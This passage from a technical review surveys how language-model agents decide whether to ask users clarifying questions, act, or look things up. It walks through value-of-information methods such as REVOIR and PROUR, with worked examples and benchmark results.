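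The first method isn't practical, because the designer would already have to know what the user wants. The training can be used in practice, but each group in that experiment had only ten people. A closer fit also didn't always help. The system learned comparatively poor reward functions from the answers of people trained to judge by points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that training people to judge by the quality of decisions didn't carry over because it was tiring.

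All the participants had learned the game's scoring rules beforehand, so they knew what counted as good. The experiments therefore show that an interface can change how people express a preference they already have, but outside the laboratory a person may not have formed one yet.

### Preferences that form during the answer

The theory so far assumes that ω exists before the agent asks about it. Psychologists have long doubted this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews the evidence, including Paul Slovic's 1995 argument that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments on preference reversal, people choose A over B when they compare the two directly but rate B higher on a numerical scale. People also choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", although the two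 mean the same thing.

A question may change the preference it is meant to measure. Suppose a renter has never thought about gated communities. The agent asks her to compare two homes that differ only in the gate, and she decides that she likes gates, so the agent recommends a gated home. If that preference lasts, the question helped her. If it fades before she moves in, the agent has recommended a home based on a passing preference that its own question prompted.

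Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge the objection and call the assumption of a fixed utility function a "methodological convenience". They try to limit the problem by asking for comparisons instead of numbers and by allowing for noise. They also think helping people discover and construct preferences is an important part of a recommender's job. Their main reply is that a system still has to find out what the preferences are, however they arose.

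That reply works when a preference is stable once the user has formed it. It is weaker when her answer depends on how the agent asked, because inconsistency is random in the noise models. Random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but the effect of a particular wording doesn't if the agent keeps using it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* accepts that it is reasonable to treat choosing A over B in 75 per cent of contexts as a weak preference for A. But an agent that selects its questions also selects the contexts, and it has no reason to sample them evenly.

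*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that designers should measure and govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time. This is a research proposal, not a tested method of choosing questions. As a more modest check, the agent could ask for the same comparison in two forms, as the experiments on preference reversal did, and trust the answer less if the two disagree. This would use up one of its questions.

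## How do language-model agents decide what to ask?

Every method so far starts from a list of questions, or from a rule that generates one, such as "compare any two homes". An agent built on a large language model has no such list. It can ask the user anything, she can reply in any words, and her request may have meanings that no designer listed. So the agent can't list its allowed queries, the possible answers or the preferences ω, and it has no table of what each decision is worth to each type of user.

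Designers usually let the language model fill all of these gaps. It generates a few things the user might mean and a few questions to ask, predicts how the user might answer each question, and scores the action it would take after each answer. The EVOI formula stays the same, but the model estimates almost every number in it.

### One cycle, step by step

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a method called REVOIR. One request in their tests was to say who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a 1947 film with a 1994 remake and several television versions. REVOIR handles such a request like this:

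1. The model writes five readings of the request, each of which should lead to a different answer. It scores from 0 to 10 how well each reading fits the conversation. Dividing by the total turns these scores into probabilities, which serve as the belief ψ.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each reading. These scores stand in for v(u, ω), and their average, weighted by the belief, is the value of answering now.
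3. The model writes five candidate questions, which serve as the allowed queries.
4. For each question, the model plays the user once under each reading. The 25 imagined replies take the place of the response model.
5. After each imagined reply, the model rescores the readings, drafts a new answer and scores that. The weighted average is the value of asking.
6. The program subtracts a penalty if messages run over a word budget, such as 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user. This is the only number that a person sets.
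7. If the best question is worth more than answering now, the agent asks it, and the real reply starts the cycle again. Otherwise the agent gives its drafted answer.

(The printed formula applies the budget to each message, which would make nearly every short question free. The program probably counts the whole conversation, since the agent asked more questions when the budget was larger.)

Suppose the model gives the 1947 film a probability of 0.6, the remake 0.3 and a television version 0.1, and drafts an answer that names only the star of the 1947 film. That answer is worth 0.6. Asking which version the user means would always lead to a correct answer, so it is worth 1, or 0.9 after the 0.1 penalty for asking. Asking whether she means a film or a television version is worth only 0.7 before the penalty, because the agent would still have to guess between the two films. The agent therefore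 asks which version she means.

When a user asks who starred in a film that has several versions, an agent can name the star of each one instead of asking which version the user means. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did this unprompted, and when it reasoned for more than the minimum, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions. The scoring didn't penalise length. In Viappiani and Boutilier's terms, such an answer is a menu from which the user picks the line she wanted. If one answer suits every type of user, asking a question can't improve it. This works for film trivia but not for booking flights, because an agent can't book four and let the traveller choose one.

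### Which guarantees survive

The theory's guarantees mostly don't hold for language-model agents, but its central idea still applies: a question is worth asking if the answer would improve what the agent does.

For example, the proof that EVOI is never negative requires the revised beliefs to average back to the original one. Bayes' rule ensures this, but having a model rescore its readings after each reply does not. Suppose the flight agent thinks the traveller will need a refund with probability 0.1, and considers asking whether she prefers tea or coffee, which is irrelevant. If the model, when prompted again, gives 0.1 after "tea" and 0.05 after "coffee", the expected loss on a cheap fare falls from 10 to an average of 7.5, and the question appears to be worth 2.5. If the model gives 0.15 after "coffee" instead, the question appears to be worth −2.5. Dong and colleagues' agent has the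 same weakness because it also re-estimates its belief with a new prompt.

The proof also needs the agent to be able to fall back on its old decision. REVOIR drafts a new answer after each reply, and the new draft may be worse than the old one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues bound this loss. Let D be the range of possible values, and suppose each draft comes within ε of the best possible answer with probability at least 1 − δ. If the agent keeps the best of K independent drafts, its expected shortfall is at most:

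ε + (D − ε) · δ^K

With D = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, the bound is 0.05 for five drafts but 0.34 for one. The question-answering experiments used one draft. Keeping the old draft as a candidate would be a simple fix.

Guarantees about finding the best question apply less well to language-model agents. Cohn's bound for DEER and the guarantees for greedy menus both assume that the agent can search a known set. A language-model agent instead picks the best of the five questions that the model wrote, by the model's own estimates, with no limit on how much better a sixth might have been. The model can also miss readings, although REVOIR may propose new ones after each reply and so could add one that it left out at first.

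### Does the calculation pay?

With so many estimates in the formula, only experiments can show whether it is still useful. In January 2026 Dong and colleagues tested it on tasks where the agent at least knew the possible answers. In one, it had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases, for a reward of 10. The model wrote five yes/no questions at a time, and the agent asked the best one if its estimated value exceeded a fixed cost. The combined score adds up ten animal games and one diagnosis and subtracts the cost of every question. With GPT-4.1, the results were:

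| Rule for asking | Score at 0.01 per question | Score at 0.05 per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Best fixed number of questions | 14.40 | 8.30 |
| Stop at the best confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Estimated value of the question | 14.14 | 9.07 |

Allowing up to 20 questions every time worked slightly better when the penalty for each question was close to zero, but estimating values worked better at the higher penalty. The main advantage of estimating values is that it needs no trial runs. The best fixed limit was 20 questions at one penalty and 10 at the other, and a designer would have to find the best limit separately for each task. Someone must still set the penalty for a question and decide that a diagnosis matters ten times as much as an animal.

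The paper illustrates the effect of the stakes with one medical game and one animal-guessing game. In the medical game, an agent that stopped at 90 per cent confidence asked nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The agent that estimated values asked thirteen and correctly diagnosed constipation. In the animal game, the agent that estimated values stopped after eight questions, at 55 per cent confidence, and correctly guessed an alpaca, while the other agent asked seventeen.

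In a flight task, the agent saw five of a user's past choices and had to predict which of three new flights she would prefer. It asked 1.5 questions on average and earned the same reward as an agent that always asked four.

The method did badly when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates can't lose by asking, on average, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. So the model was probably overvaluing its questions. This fits a check of its stated probabilities, which were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diseases.

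REVOIR faced a harder test, in which the agent had no list of possible intents. The test set had 200 ambiguous questions with 380 intended readings between them, and another language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. These are some of the results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, when the agent's first answer was final:

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
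| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Information gain, smallest word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Information gain, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Prompt the model to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| The same prompt, choosing among 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Answer with the reference answer in view | 0 | 0.619 |

The differences in correctness are small, and REVOIR didn't have the highest score, but it reached a similar score with fewer questions than most of the other methods. An agent using information gain kept asking after its answers had stopped improving, as expected, because information gain doesn't account for how the agent will use the user's reply.

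Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason, without REVOIR. Above a low level of reasoning effort, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve consistently. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to refine an answer based on the interpretation it had already chosen.

### Acting first and waiting for a correction

A person who gets the wrong answer often just says so. An agent that expects this can treat its own first attempt as a kind of question. REVOIR includes this in the value of acting:

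value of acting = value of the draft + Pr(correction) · (value of the next draft − cost of the correction)

The agent estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the probability of the likeliest reading, which gives 0.4 in the Santa example. If correcting the agent takes the user as much effort as answering a question, 0.1, acting first has an expected value of 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, compared with 0.9 for asking first. Both approaches end with the right answer, but acting first takes effort from the user only when the first guess is wrong.

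In the experiments, letting users correct answers cut the number of questions REVOIR asked at the largest budget from 5.6 to 2.6, and users made 1.3 corrections. At the smallest budget, questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but questions and corrections together interrupted the user 2.2 times, slightly more often than before. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were possible, even though asking was less necessary.

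Answering first works in these tests because the only harm from a wrong answer is having to correct it. In the example, asking first becomes better again if a wrong first attempt does the user more than 0.15 of additional harm. A wrong fact about a film does less harm than that, while buying the wrong non-refundable ticket does far more. REVOIR's formula can include this harm, but the question-answering experiments penalized only the words used.

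### Training a model to ask

Imagining dozens of replies before every message is slow. With Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR processed 10,600 to 21,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per conversation, compared with 2,600 for the simple reasoning prompt. A designer can instead do the calculation during training, so that the finished model writes a good question directly.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, did this for agents that use tools, such as a shop's order database. Their clarifier is a separate small model. After each use of a tool, it either asks the user a question or asks nothing. In training, it earns:

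reward = log Pr(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log Pr(goal | conversation)

Here "goal" is the text of what the user wants, and each logarithm is averaged over the tokens of that text. The reward measures the information gained about the user's actual goal, whereas ordinary information gain is averaged over all the goals she might have. The reward for asking nothing is zero, and the reward for a pointless question can be negative because the question clutters the conversation and makes the goal harder to predict. The true goal is needed only to train the clarifier.

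During training, the simulated user must reveal details only when asked a specific question. Otherwise, the clarifier could earn its reward by asking a vague question and letting the user explain everything.

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on 500 retail conversations from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With a small agent model, the success rates were:

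| Help for the agent | Success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained clarifier | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained clarifier | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| The user's full goal, given at the start | 18.0% | 0 |

The last row puts the gain in perspective. Questions can't be expected to add much more than full knowledge of the goal would, and the trained clarifier came very close to that. The agent still failed four tasks in five, for reasons that had little to do with what the user wanted. Across five agent models, the average success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.0 per cent. (The paper gives 27.3, which doesn't match its figures for the individual models.)

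Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, used information gain earlier, when building the training data. They had five different language models answer the same request and grouped the answers by meaning. If the answers disagreed, the request was probably unclear. They measured disagreement by entropy, with a threshold of 0.45. One differing answer among five gives an entropy of 0.50 nats, so any disagreement exceeded the threshold. Another model judged whether the request lacked essential information, and a further model decided when the two assessments conflicted.

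For each unclear request, a model wrote three questions and imagined a reply to each. The five models then answered again, and the question that most reduced their disagreement became the training example. About 10,000 such examples were enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters, which makes its decision in one pass. On one benchmark, choosing questions by information gain raised how often the trained model asked about the right missing detail from 43 to 55 per cent.

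The final model was right about whether to ask in 82, 87 and 65 per cent of cases on three benchmarks. An earlier system trained on about 120,000 examples got 81, 90 and 64 per cent. These scores compare the model's questions with reference questions, and don't measure whether the user got a better answer. Disagreement between models is also an imperfect sign of an unclear request, because models can disagree about a clear one when some of them have the facts wrong.

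Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR, which calculates values at run time, with trained models in two settings, and REVOIR did better in both. On the ambiguous questions, when the first answer was final, versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ask scored about 0.45, lower than the untrained model scored by answering directly. In the second setting, a simulated kitchen, an agent had to cook for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of the preferences of people it had no examples of, and 59 per cent for people whose preferences it had seen. With no examples from anyone, it satisfied about 50 per cent. A model that earlier researchers had trained for the task satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also lets a designer change the penalty for asking a question without retraining anything.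 But the trained clarifiers need far less computation for each message, and one trained on retail tasks also helped with airline tasks.

### Asking the user or checking the world

If knowing the user's goal hardly helps, the agent must be missing some other information. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 19,022 moments of uncertainty in τ-bench conversations. In 89 per cent, the agent could have found what it needed using its tools, the shop's rules or the earlier conversation. The other 11 per cent concerned something that only the user knew. A language model labelled the moments, and the researchers then checked the labels. These shares would surely be different for an agent with no database to consult.

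One example is a traveller who wants to move to a later flight. One agent asks what she means by "later" but also asks for her ticket number, which it could have looked up. Another looks up everything and never asks what "later" means, so it books the wrong flight.

Their method, PROUR, tells the two kinds of uncertainty apart by imagining that it knew the goal. A model proposes five versions of what the user might want and, for each, estimates the probability of every candidate next action. Write H̄ for the average entropy of these five distributions, and H(mix) for the entropy of their average. Then:

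uncertainty about the user = H(mix) − H̄

uncertainty about the world = H̄

Suppose the user's "later" could equally mean this evening or tomorrow, and the agent knows exactly what to do in either case. The distribution over actions has zero entropy under each meaning, but the two meanings lead to different actions, so the uncertainty about the user is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the agent should ask her. Now suppose she has said "this evening", but the agent can't tell whether her fare allows changes and is evenly split between two actions. All the distributions are the same, so the whole 0.69 is uncertainty about the world, and the agent should look up the fare rules. PROUR asks the user if the uncertainty about her exceeds 0.25. If it doesn't, and the uncertainty about the world exceeds 0.20, PROUR checks the world. It considers the user first because her answer may affect what it needs to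 look up.

Both quantities are entropies, so they do not account for the stakes. The thresholds also need tuning, which Li and colleagues did using 240 labelled decisions. When they switched to a different model, setting new thresholds raised success from 33 to 37 per cent. A small model writes both the questions and the checks, and it was trained with an extended version of the reward that Deng and colleagues used.

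| What the agent could do besides act | Retail | Airline | Average success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Only ask the user | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Only check the world | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Either, chosen by a simple prompt | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| Either, chosen by PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

Asking the user helped more on average than checking the world, although only 11 per cent of the uncertainty was about the user. Extra checks added less because the ordinary agent could already use its tools, whereas only the user could supply her preferences. How often an agent is unsure of something therefore doesn't show how much it would gain by finding out.

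The full method asked the user 2.2 questions and made 4.8 checks per task. It was slow, making about 30 model calls per decision and taking more than 11 minutes per task. With a stronger agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it raised the success rate from 37 to 48 per cent.

### Recognising that no question is needed

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when a missing preference matters, using problems small enough for an exact program to work out the right response. In one kind of problem, a group is choosing an apartment, and the agent doesn't know the result of one comparison between apartments. If the same apartment is best either way, the question has an EVOI of zero and the agent should simply choose. If the best apartment depends on the result, the agent should ask. If no apartment meets the group's limits on rent and commuting time, no answer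 about preferences can help, so the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the limits.

The problems came in matched pairs. The same thing was missing or in doubt in both, but only one called for a question or a change. On 4,320 problems, GPT-6-Astra chose the right type of response 92.6 per cent of the time, and it got both problems right in 85.6 per cent of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it should have acted without a question or a change, as were 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551 errors. Both models nearly always recognised when a question or a change was needed, but had more trouble recognising when neither was.

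How the prompt described the required response made a surprising difference. On half of the problems, Li and colleagues tried three versions of the instructions. The table shows the share of pairs with both halves right:

| Model | Original instructions | Required contents spelled out | Supporting evidence also required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 85.7% | 89.2% | 95.2% |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 74.1% | 81.7% | 88.7% |
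| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84.4% | 91.6% | 94.0% |

The evidence the models wrote down included, for example, the best action under each possible preference. Any calculation of the expected value of information (EVOI) also starts by identifying these actions. If a model writes down the same apartment as the best choice under two different preferences, it has good reason not to ask which one the user holds. By contrast, reminding the models that they could ask or propose a change had little effect.

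In the tests of REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini had the opposite problem and asked too little. The models were different, but so was how obvious it was that information was missing. The apartment problem states outright that a preference is missing, which may prompt a model to ask, whereas a question about Santa gives no sign that there are several films. In both cases, the models seem to respond more to whether something looks missing than to whether it would change the decision.

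### Who answered the questions?

| Study | What it optimises | When it calculates | What it assumes about the user | Who replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Gain in the final decision, minus a cost per question | Before each message | She picks from a few fixed answers | No live users |
| Deng and colleagues | Probability of the true goal | In training | She has a fixed goal and answers specific questions | A language model |
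| Yang and colleagues | Agreement between several models' answers | While building training data | One reply settles the matter | A language model |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Quality of the final result, minus a cost for words or questions | Before each message | She notices and corrects a wrong answer | A language model |
| *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* | Certainty about the goal or the next action | In training and before each step | She has a fixed goal, and the tools hold the other facts | A language model |
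| *Ask, Relax, or Act?* | Nothing; it tests existing models | Not applicable | Her answer fills the gap exactly | Preset feedback, in one test |

None of these studies reports a live user answering an agent's questions. Yang and colleagues had experts and ordinary users compare the outputs of different models. The participants mostly preferred the trained model's output, though less clearly when the other model was large.

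Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user more directly. Nine people read finished conversations, imagined that they had made the original request, and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Six of those 10 answers conflicted with what the person making the request was supposed to have in mind, so the readers may have been too lenient. Real users may also let mistakes pass, which would be a problem for an agent that acts first and relies on users to correct it.

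REVOIR also kept most of its advantage when the simulated user was inattentive and gave one reply in five like "just go with your best guess". This test is useful but mild, because the simulated user still had a fixed intention and never got tired of the conversation. The simulated user and the agent's internal model of the user were also both language models, so they probably resembled each other more than either resembles a person. A penalty of 0.05 per question, or a budget of 50 words, is just as artificial, because it is a designer's guess about how much a user minds being asked.
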